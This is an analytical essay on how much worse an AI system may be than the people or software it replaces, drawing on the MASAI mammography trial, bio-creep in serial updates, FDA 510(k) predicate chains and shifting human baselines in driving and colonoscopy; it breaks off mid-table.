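Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologists rolled a die before each session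 to decide which group's images to read. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, 92% of mammograms were scored 1 to 9.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if no more are scheduled. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The researchers allowed at most 20% more of them in the AI group than in the control group. Lång and colleagues explain that they chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload, so they were openly trading possible harm for saved labour.

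The researchers could also stop the trial if detection in the AI group fell to an absolute threshold of 3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with the usual 5. This was a loose limit, since detection could have fallen by almost 40% without reaching it. When they checked, detection in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000.

The main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The AI-supported method passed because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.2.

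Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial did observe that difference, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* noted that it wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The small number of cancers made the 20% margin hard to meet. There were only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the upper end of the confidence interval was about a third above the estimated ratio. It would be below 1.2 only if the AI group had at least 10% fewer interval cancers than the control group. By a rough calculation, AI screening that was exactly as good as the control method would have passed less than a quarter of the time. Lång and colleagues had planned for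 at least 80% power, presumably with different assumptions about the number of cancers or the benefit of the software.

The margin looks more generous compared with the benefit of the second reader, which is the closest thing here to *M1*. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The margin allowed a 20% increase from 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, or 0.35 more. Even if every cancer that only the second reader finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer, the margin allowed a loss of 80% of that benefit. Some of those cancers would probably have stayed hidden for longer, so the margin could have exceeded the whole benefit. The trial's interval cancer results alone therefore can't rule out that the software did almost nothing to make up for the missing reader.

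The other results make that unlikely. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. It caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues were concerned that the AI group had 60 cancers still confined to the place where they began, compared with 38 in the control group, because these are the most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

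Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 against 109,692). At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time.

These results might not hold elsewhere. The trial used one model of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and most of its radiologists were experienced. They also knew when they were the only reader, which may have made them more careful than they would be after years of routine use. The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. Version 2.1 is probably an improvement, but the trial did not test it.

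### Who gains from the loss, and who should approve it

Any margin will let some worse candidates pass. In the trial with 4,700 people per group and a 2-point margin, a candidate whose true rate of harm was 1 point higher than the incumbent's would pass about 35% of the time. Whoever sets the margin accepts that risk on other people's behalf, and there is no reason to accept it unless the replacement offers some other benefit.

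In medicine, patients usually get some other benefit in return for accepting a treatment that may be slightly worse. Fleming (2007) describes non-inferiority trials as a way to check that a treatment with other advantages is "not unacceptably worse" than the standard one. A drug might be slightly less effective but have fewer side effects, or come as a pill instead of an injection. The FDA allows a wider *M2* for a drug that is safer or easier to tolerate, and wants a narrower one if treatment failure is irreversible.

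Even so, the agency has accepted margins for deaths. Its 1995 position was that a new therapy for a life-threatening disease must be as effective as the approved alternatives, which, read literally, would allow no margin. Yet the evidence for reteplase only had to rule out about one extra death per 100 patients.

When an AI system replaces a person, the main advantage is often that it costs less. It may also work at night, answer sooner or serve people who would otherwise have no one. These benefits don't always go to the people who bear the risk. A patient who chooses a less effective drug because it has milder side effects gets the benefit as well as the harm. But if a company replaces the nurses who answer its phones with a slightly worse chatbot and keeps the savings, callers get worse service and nothing in return.

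How much worse a replacement may be can depend heavily on how the savings are used, as MASAI's margin shows. For every 100,000 women, the margin allowed up to 35 extra interval cancers in return for saving about 1,800 hours of radiologists' time, or roughly 50 hours per extra cancer. In 50 hours, radiologists could double-read mammograms from about 1,200 more women and, at the control group's detection rate, find about six cancers. If a clinic had a backlog, patients as a whole might therefore gain even if the software was worse by the full margin. If the clinic cut its staff instead, the women would have accepted the extra risk with no benefit except perhaps lower taxes. In a comment quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that the time saved might shorten waiting times, though patients would benefit only if hospitals used it that way.

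Anyone who sets a margin for how much worse an AI system may be than what it replaces should also state who will benefit and how. They should give the possible loss as a number of people as well as a percentage, because "35 more cancers per 100,000 women" is easier to judge than "a ratio of 1.2".

The developer shouldn't approve the trade, since it profits from a wide margin. An organisation that buys the system and keeps the savings shouldn't decide alone either. Where people can choose for themselves, it is fairest to tell them about the possible loss of safety and let them decide. Someone might reasonably prefer a chatbot that answers immediately to a slightly safer nurse who calls back tomorrow. But they have that choice only if the nurse is still available, and she may not be if the chatbot has replaced her.

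Individual consent is harder to arrange for a whole screening programme. Sweden's ethical review authority approved MASAI and waived the need for written consent. Women received information about the trial with their invitations and could opt out, and only 127 of the first 80,160 did. This suggests that few objected to taking part, but it is weak evidence that they accepted the margin, because most people stay with the default. An independent body that includes patients could reasonably accept a margin on behalf of the women screened, provided it publishes its reasons and approves only one replacement at a time. If the same margin were granted repeatedly, the losses could add up to a much larger one.

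Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with driverless cars, and most of them gain little from a cheaper taxi. A regulator has to decide for them, and would struggle to justify any margin that left them less safe than they are now.

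## How small losses add up over successive replacements

Suppose an AI system gets 90% of cases right, and a regulator allows each new version to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one it replaces. If ten replacements in a row use the whole margin, the tenth gets only 70% right. Every version passed its test, but few people would have approved the tenth as a direct replacement for the original. Medical researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new version need only be about as good as the last one approved.

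When the margin is a ratio, the losses compound. The MASAI trial allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. If each replacement used that margin in full, the number of interval cancers would about double after four replacements (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1) and be about six times as high after ten. Similarly, if each new drug has to keep only half of its predecessor's benefit, about 3% of the original benefit could be left after five replacements.

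A candidate that is worse by the whole margin will rarely pass, but one that is almost that much worse can pass if the test is large. With a million cases in each group, a version 1.8 points below its predecessor's 90% would pass a test with a 2-point margin more than 99% of the time. More data makes each decision more accurate, but it also lets a developer use up more of the margin at each replacement.

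### What each update is compared with

This problem is more pressing for software because a company can replace it every month. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies update medical AI under a plan the agency had approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what would happen if updates under such a plan were approved automatically.

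They assumed a company might propose any change, including a harmful one. It might want a cheaper model that needs fewer measurements from each patient, or it might mistake a quirk of its training data for an improvement. Drug and device makers have also changed products for purely commercial reasons, such as extending a patent or making it harder for competitors to compare their products.

The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it correctly classifies, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly classifies. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if at least one measure improves and neither falls by more than a set margin, which they set at 5 percentage points.

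This sounds like a sensible rule, but a company can satisfy it at every step while making the software worse. Suppose each version loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 3 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 4 | 76.25% | 80% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures fall by 1.25 points every two updates. After twenty updates, both would be at 67.5%. Version 3 would already fail a direct comparison with version 1, because it is worse on both measures.

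Small losses can add up because each version may be acceptable as "not much worse" than the one before it, even when version 3 is much worse than version 1. This can't happen if each version is better than the last on every measure, because version 3 must then be better than version 1.

Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies, including these:

- *Last version*: an update must be acceptable compared with the version now in use.
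- *First version*: an update must be acceptable compared with the version the regulator originally approved.
- *All versions*: an update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and there is a limit on the expected number of mistaken approvals.

The limit is needed because any test might pass a bad update. If a company submits 15 bad updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, it can expect 0.75 mistaken approvals. The all-versions policy keeps the expected number at or below 0.2 over a moving window of 15 rounds. If that allowance is split evenly over 15 proposals, each can have about a 1.3% chance of passing by mistake. As old tests leave the window, their share of the error allowance becomes available for new ones. Without a window, the allowance would eventually run out and no further update could pass.

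A variant gives the company extra budget whenever it proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues gave no credit for approval alone, because a company could earn approvals by switching back and forth between two models that were each acceptable compared with the other.

### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity under each policy and, for comparison, under a policy of never updating.

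| Simulation | Never update | Last version | First version | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small alternating losses, at the end | 79% | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Quality rises and falls, at the end | 70% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Large improvements, average over the run | 68% | 77% | 78% | 75% |

The small alternating losses follow the pattern in the example above. When updates had to match only the last version, about nine passed over 200 rounds, and both measures fell by about 7 points. Nine updates that followed the pattern exactly would have lowered each measure by about 5.6 points, so the ones that passed were somewhat worse on average. When updates had to match all earlier versions, only about one passed and accuracy fell only slightly.

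Comparing updates with the first version also prevented most of the decline, but it did badly when the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The first version was only about 70% accurate, so once the software reached 80% it could lose most of that gain and still pass. About 42 updates passed, and quality rose and fell with the company's proposals.

The last-version policy did slightly better than the all-versions policy in that simulation. Each of its tests allowed a higher chance of a mistaken approval, which also made real improvements easier to approve. Creep was not a problem there, presumably because declining versions got worse on both measures at once and so failed the requirement to improve on one. Comparing updates only with the last version is most dangerous when a loss on one measure comes with a small gain on another, which could easily happen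 when a company tries to make a model cheaper.

Stricter testing also has a cost. In the simulation of large improvements, every proposal was 4% better on both measures than the version in use. The all-versions policy approved them more slowly, so over the run the software missed about 18 more of every 1,000 ill patients than under the last-version policy. By the end, the policies had reached almost the same accuracy. (The paper's text mentions a 4% difference between some of the final versions, but its table shows none.)

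All of this assumes that the patients and the disease stay much the same. In one simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average than the version in use but better at certain times. The all-versions policy approved some of them at those times, and final accuracy was 63%, compared with 77% for software that was never updated. That gap partly reflects when the simulation stopped, but the software without updates was still about 2.5 points more accurate on average over the whole run.

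Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using their policies. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) proposes approval rules for shifting conditions.

### Whether it happens with drugs

The evidence that bio-creep occurs in drug trials is mixed. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson, who later co-wrote the software study, looked for it by simulating chains of 11 trials. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten tested whether a new drug kept at least half the effect of an approved one. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions and counted how many led to the approval of a drug with little or no effect.

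When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, this happened in at most 6% of chains, and under many assumptions it never happened. When the drugs worked for a shrinking share of patients, it happened in up to 16.3%. Larger trials helped much less in that case. Having five times as many events (the deaths or relapses that a trial counts) lowered the worst rate from 6% to 1% with constant effects, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% with declining ones.

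The low rates depend on accounting for the uncertainty from earlier trials, which a simple comparison with the last version leaves out. Everson-Stewart and Emerson estimated each new drug's effect against a placebo by adding up both the results and the uncertainty along the chain. If each trial has a standard error of 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of 0.4 after four trials, so a drug late in the chain needs a better result to pass. When they ignored the earlier uncertainty, ineffective drugs won approval in as many as 48% of chains.

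Even with the correct method, the rate reached 23% in one simulation where drug effects were declining and each new drug tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard. This case may be the most similar to software, since developers often build a new version from the old one. But AI developers can usually collect far more data than the small trials in that simulation provided, and their new versions may be better on average.

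These figures also leave out smaller losses. The original drug reduced the rate of events by a third, and Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a later drug as ineffective only if it reduced the rate by about 9% or less. A drug could lose more than half of the original benefit without being counted as ineffective. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) instead treats the loss of a meaningful part of the benefit as bio-creep.

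Real trials give some reassurance. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) collected the results of 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were, on average, slightly better than the old ones. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

The same research group was more worried three years later. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins in 174 trials and estimated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the old one. The answer depends on what share of the treatments entering trials are worse, which nobody knows. About 36% of the treatments that pass will be worse if that share is 50%, and about 52% if it is 69%.

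The second study doesn't contradict the first, because its more worrying figure comes from assuming that most new treatments are worse. If the 63 trials are typical, the milder assumption seems closer to the truth. Particular fields could still be declining without the average showing it. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns about coronary stents and artificial heart valves, for which some trials have allowed the new product over 50% more bad outcomes. Two successive replacements that each had 50% more bad outcomes would more than double the rate.

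Poorly run trials make creep more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients receive the other group's treatment, the chance of passing a treatment that is worse by the full margin can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. That treatment may then become the comparator for the next trial.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

Most medical devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*. The predicate may have entered the market in the same way, so approvals can rest on a long chain of comparisons. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how repeated clearances can lead to devices that differ from earlier ones in material, power source or even target body part. It cites metal-on-metal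 hip implants and surgical meshes, whose failures researchers have partly blamed on this process.

One surgical mesh sold before 1976, when the current regulatory system began, has 183 descendants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for evidence supporting the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predated the system, six had no summary in the public database, and the summaries for the other three contained no clinical data.

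In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the lineage of 98 AI programs that help radiologists to find or prioritise disease. All 25 programs in the two categories that help with diagnosis descended from two products, QuantX, which analyses breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, which finds broken bones.

OsteoDetect was the predicate for Transpara, the mammogram software later used in the MASAI trial. Transpara then became the most common predicate for other breast cancer programs. In another branch, the maker of a program that finds collapsed lungs claimed it was equivalent to one that finds fractures. The maker of a QuantX descendant that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound claimed it was equivalent to one that looks for breast lesions, also on ultrasound.

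Here the task changes, whereas in bio-creep performance falls a little at each step. A fracture detector's sensitivity can't be used to decide how many tumours a mammogram program should find. Transpara may be an excellent program, but the good evidence for that comes from MASAI, not from its resemblance to OsteoDetect. Youssef and colleagues accept that these clearances may satisfy the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence, but that definition isn't strict enough to show that two programs are equally good at the same job.

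The chains can also grow quickly. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 159 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 went through 510(k). Their predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, a pace that would produce four or five generations in a decade. More than a third of the predicates did not use AI. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether accuracy was declining along a chain, because only 29% of the public summaries for that year's devices gave both sensitivity and specificity.

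Independent clinical evidence is also scarce. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

### When the ancestor was faulty

American law lets a company use a faulty medical device as its reference, unlike the French and EU railway rules. The company can do this even after the device has had a Class I recall, which the FDA reserves for faults likely to cause serious harm or death.

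*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021 and found that 44% had predicates with Class I recalls. MedTech Dive gives the number as 56, which is 44% of about 127, so the percentage presumably covers only the devices whose predicates the researchers could trace.

Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that 104 of the recalled devices had served as predicates, and 50 of those had descendants that also had Class I recalls. The researchers calculated that a device with a recalled predicate was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall itself.

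A ban on using recalled devices as predicates would prevent only some of these cases, because only about a quarter of the faulty predicates had been recalled before the next device was cleared. For the rest, the FDA would have had to check the devices descended from each predicate after recalling it.

The type of product may also explain some of the link. An infusion pump is more likely to harm someone than a tongue depressor, and so is the pump it was modelled on. In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), Everhart, Sen and colleagues looked more broadly at how predicates relate to recalls. According to MedTech Dive, they found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because problems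 with an old design have had time to emerge.

These findings do not show that comparison is a more dangerous route to market than a full review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices approved through the FDA's full review had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, which is unsurprising because the full review handles the riskiest products. For AI devices, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, but it raised concerns about how often the task changed along a chain, especially in radiology.

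### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also approve new products as variants of old ones. The first Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, and in 2017 the American regulator certified the 737 MAX as a derivative of it. This let the review concentrate on what Boeing had changed.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down so that the plane would handle more like the earlier models. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and during development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

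The crashes resemble bio-creep in that reviewers who look mainly at the differences from an approved design can miss how those differences affect the whole. They were not a case of it, since there was no series of small, measured losses. An international panel that reviewed the certification recommended evaluating every change in the context of the entire aircraft. Comparing a few measures of performance with those of an earlier 737 would probably not have revealed the problem, because the software caused no trouble while the sensor worked.

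### Keeping the losses from adding up

The simplest remedy is an *anchor*, a fixed reference version that every later candidate is also tested against. In the opening example, a 2-point margin against the original version would keep accuracy at 88% or above, apart from testing errors, no matter how many updates followed. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that researchers testing migraine drugs base their margins partly on the comparator's original placebo trials.

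But a fixed anchor allows later versions to lose improvements. If the fifth version reaches 96%, the anchor still allows the sixth to fall to 88%, which would triple the number of errors. The regulator can prevent this by raising the anchor whenever a company proves that a version is better, and never lowering it.

China's medical regulator uses a form of anchor for retrained software. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the regulator compares the software's performance with that of the last registered version, so a company cannot hide a large decline in a series of unregistered updates. The company must register the software again if the difference is statistically significant. But a small test may fail to detect a real decline, so it would be safer to make the company show that any loss was below a set margin.

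An anchor also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly test against it on the same cases, because they may learn to improve the score without improving the software. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project, begun in 2020, to develop methods for approving frequent updates while reusing one set of test data.

Another remedy is a cumulative loss budget, which limits the total loss over a product's lifetime. Feng and colleagues instead limit the number of mistaken approvals, not the amount of accuracy lost. With a budget of 2 points, a company that lost 0.5 points in one update would have 1.5 left for all the others. If later gains could refill the budget without limit, the rule would be equivalent to an anchor at the first version. If they couldn't, the company would have to keep most of its improvements, but it might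 eventually be unable to trade a loss on one measure for a gain on another, even when the trade was harmless.

Adding up measured losses is also less precise than comparing the newest version directly with the oldest. If each of ten comparisons has a standard error of 0.5 points, their total has a standard error of about 1.6, whereas a direct comparison of the same size would have one of 0.5. A loss budget is therefore most useful when nobody can test the original again, for example because a company has dismissed the people its software replaced.

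The regulator could instead require every version to be better than the last. Apart from testing errors, this prevents any decline on whatever the test measures, but proving a small improvement takes a large trial. If the old version harms 10% of users and the new one 9%, a trial needs about 18,000 people per group for a 90% chance of showing that the new one is better, compared with about 2,000 for the same chance of showing that it is no more than 2 points worse. The requirement would also block a version that was equally safe and much cheaper. It makes most sense when the replacement offers users no other benefit.

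None of these rules can detect a problem that the test doesn't measure, so someone also has to review the whole system from time to time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts analyze it comprehensively every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly limits how far a company can extend a chain of comparisons. Periodic reviews without such rules could come too late, because monthly updates with a 2-point margin could in principle lose 48 points in two years.

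For most software, the best combination is probably an anchor that only moves up and a full review at fixed intervals. The anchor limits the losses between reviews, and the reviewers can look for harms that the test leaves out. Both require the developer to keep old versions working. This is much easier with software than with a metro line or a team of nurses, so a company has little excuse for deleting the version that its new system should be compared with.

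## What happens when the baseline changes

A baseline for human work describes particular people at a particular time. A company can retest an old version of its software ten years later, but nobody can retest the drivers of 2018 as they were then. The baseline can go out of date even if no AI system replaces anyone, because people may become safer or more dangerous, or their working conditions may change. A new system may also change how well people do the job, or leave so few of them doing it that nobody can measure them again. All of these are forms of *baseline drift*.

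### American drivers since 2018

The table gives US road deaths per 100 million miles, from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). The last column uses each year's rate as the baseline for an imaginary driverless car that causes 1.25 deaths over the same distance.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Is the car at least as safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.14 | No |
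| 2019 | 1.11 | No |
| 2020 | 1.34 | Yes |
| 2021 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 2022 | 1.34 | Yes |
| 2023 | 1.26 | Yes |
| 2024 | 1.19 | No |
| 2025 (projected) | 1.10 | No |

The same car is 9% safer than the traffic around it if the baseline is 2021, the worst year, but 14% more dangerous if the baseline is 2025, the best. At the about 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2025, the difference between the two baselines is roughly 9,300 deaths a year.

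Most of the rise came suddenly, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second quarter of 2020, the death rate was 31% higher than a year earlier because people drove about a quarter fewer miles but the number of deaths hardly changed. A regulator who measured a baseline that spring would have set a very lenient standard.

The rate has kept falling since, from 1.05 in the first half of 2025 to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The 1.02 figure isn't comparable with the full-year rate of 1.10, because the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

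A baseline can also appear to change when the figures come from different organisations. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 18,460 deaths for the same six months, about 10% more than NHTSA's 16,750. NHTSA counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, and the Council's definition is broader. Carrier Management (2026) gives the Council's rate as 1.12, a fall of 3.4%. Both organisations found that driving had become safer, but comparing NHTSA's 2025 figure with the Council's 2026 figure would show a rise of 7%.

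### The same people in different conditions

Human drivers can look more dangerous just because the comparison moves to different streets. According to Waymo (2025), when the company began adjusting for location in October 2024, the human benchmark for injury crashes rose by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the benchmark for crashes in which an airbag deployed rose by 18%.

As a fleet grows, its baseline needs to be updated whenever the share of its driving in each city changes. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet that does 90% of its driving in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco should have a baseline of about 2.4. If it later splits its driving equally, the baseline should be 4.3. Without the update, a fleet exactly as safe as local drivers in both cities would seem to have become 78%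 more dangerous.

Medical baselines depend on the patients in the same way. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often Norwegian doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The doctors found one in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If a clinic starts seeing a larger share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, its detection rate will fall even if its doctors are just as careful. Drug researchers face this problem whenever they rely on the constancy assumption.

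A clinic could reweight its old baseline to match its new mix of patients, as Waymo does for the streets its cars drive on, but only for differences it recorded.

### Doctors who got used to the software

A new system can also change the people it is compared with. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics installed software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

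Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation, to give doctors time to learn the system. That left 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 in their career. The researchers measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

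The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

When the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than their rate without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before it was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a regulator who took both at face value would reach opposite conclusions depending on which baseline they used. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this decline in unaided detection has affected other research. Across 20 randomised trials, software of this kind raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, and some of that gain may be because using the software had made doctors in the control groups worse at finding adenomas without it.

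It is a serious possibility, but the Polish study can't establish it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to the software, so another change that winter could have caused the drop.

Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference to the result. Age could have mattered, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had dropped from two-thirds to one-third, detection would have fallen from about 29% to 22% with no change in anyone's skill. But the median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

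Other explanations are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the software. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, since the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of patients. No one recorded how long the doctors spent looking, either.

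Much of the fall also came from a few people. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the clinics with the best rates beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if their earlier rates were partly luck. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, after the software arrived as before.

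Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Sánchez also mentions the season as a possible cause, and found only this study in a search for direct evidence that doctors lose skills by using AI. Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. In one letter, published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on the software may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

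A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. Their odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high in the last phase as in the first, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range.

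The seven less experienced doctors seemed to improve, from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last. But three of them, all with below-average rates, did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the improvement almost disappeared. A baseline can therefore change because the mix of workers changes, even if no individual gets better or worse.

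The Norwegian trial did not exactly replicate the Polish study. It used different software and counted polyps by size, and its doctors stopped using the software completely instead of alternating between days with it and days without it. The trial's result makes a large general loss of skill look less likely, but the Polish result could still be real for doctors who keep switching between the two.

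Software can also make people look worse by taking the easy cases. Suppose doctors see equal numbers of easy and hard cases and make mistakes in 1% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, for an average of 3%. If the software takes over four-fifths of the easy cases, the doctors' average rises to 4.3%, even though they are as good as before.

### When few people still do the job

AI systems may eventually replace the people they are measured against. Waymo's cars compete most directly with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but Waymo says that no public data exist on how far those drivers travel and how often they crash. Researchers could still collect these data today, but they will lose the chance if driverless taxis replace most of the drivers.

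Well before that point, there may be too few cases to learn much from. One of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase and found polyps in 4 of them, a rate of 29%. The confidence interval runs from 8% to 58%, which is too wide to be useful as a baseline. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, a clinic needs around 3,500 cases. If its doctors handle 50 a month without the software, that will take nearly six years, and their skills may change in the meantime.

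The people who still do a job after AI has taken over most of it may be unusual. If most people stop driving, those who carry on might be enthusiasts who drive very well, or people in remote places where no driverless service operates. Neither group's driving would show how the average person would have driven.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the software switched off. They mainly want doctors to be able to cope when the software fails or misleads them. These measures would also preserve a baseline to compare the software with.

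### Five ways to set the baseline

A regulator who expects the baseline to move can choose between at least five rules:

- *Frozen*: measure the incumbent once and keep that figure.
- *Rolling*: use the incumbent's most recent rate.
- *Ratchet*: use the best rate the incumbent has ever reached.
- *Reconstructed*: estimate what the rate would be today if the new system had never arrived, for instance from places that don't use it.
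- *Retained comparison group*: keep giving some randomly chosen cases to people without the system, and measure the results.

Suppose a hospital's doctors harm 100 of every 100,000 patients in year 1, and better training reduces this to 70 in year 2. From year 3, the hospital uses AI for most patients in a pilot. The hospital's patients also become sicker, which would have raised the doctors' rate to 80 even without the AI. But the doctors get out of practice and are left with mostly hard cases, so their measured rate climbs to 90, then 105, then 120. The rate also rises in the comparison group because the doctors are out of practice, but it rises more slowly because the cases there are typical.

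Each year from year 2, a company offers a new version of the software. The version passes if its rate of harm is no higher than the baseline. The table shows each baseline and the verdict.

| Year | New version | Frozen | Rolling | Ratchet | Reconstructed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
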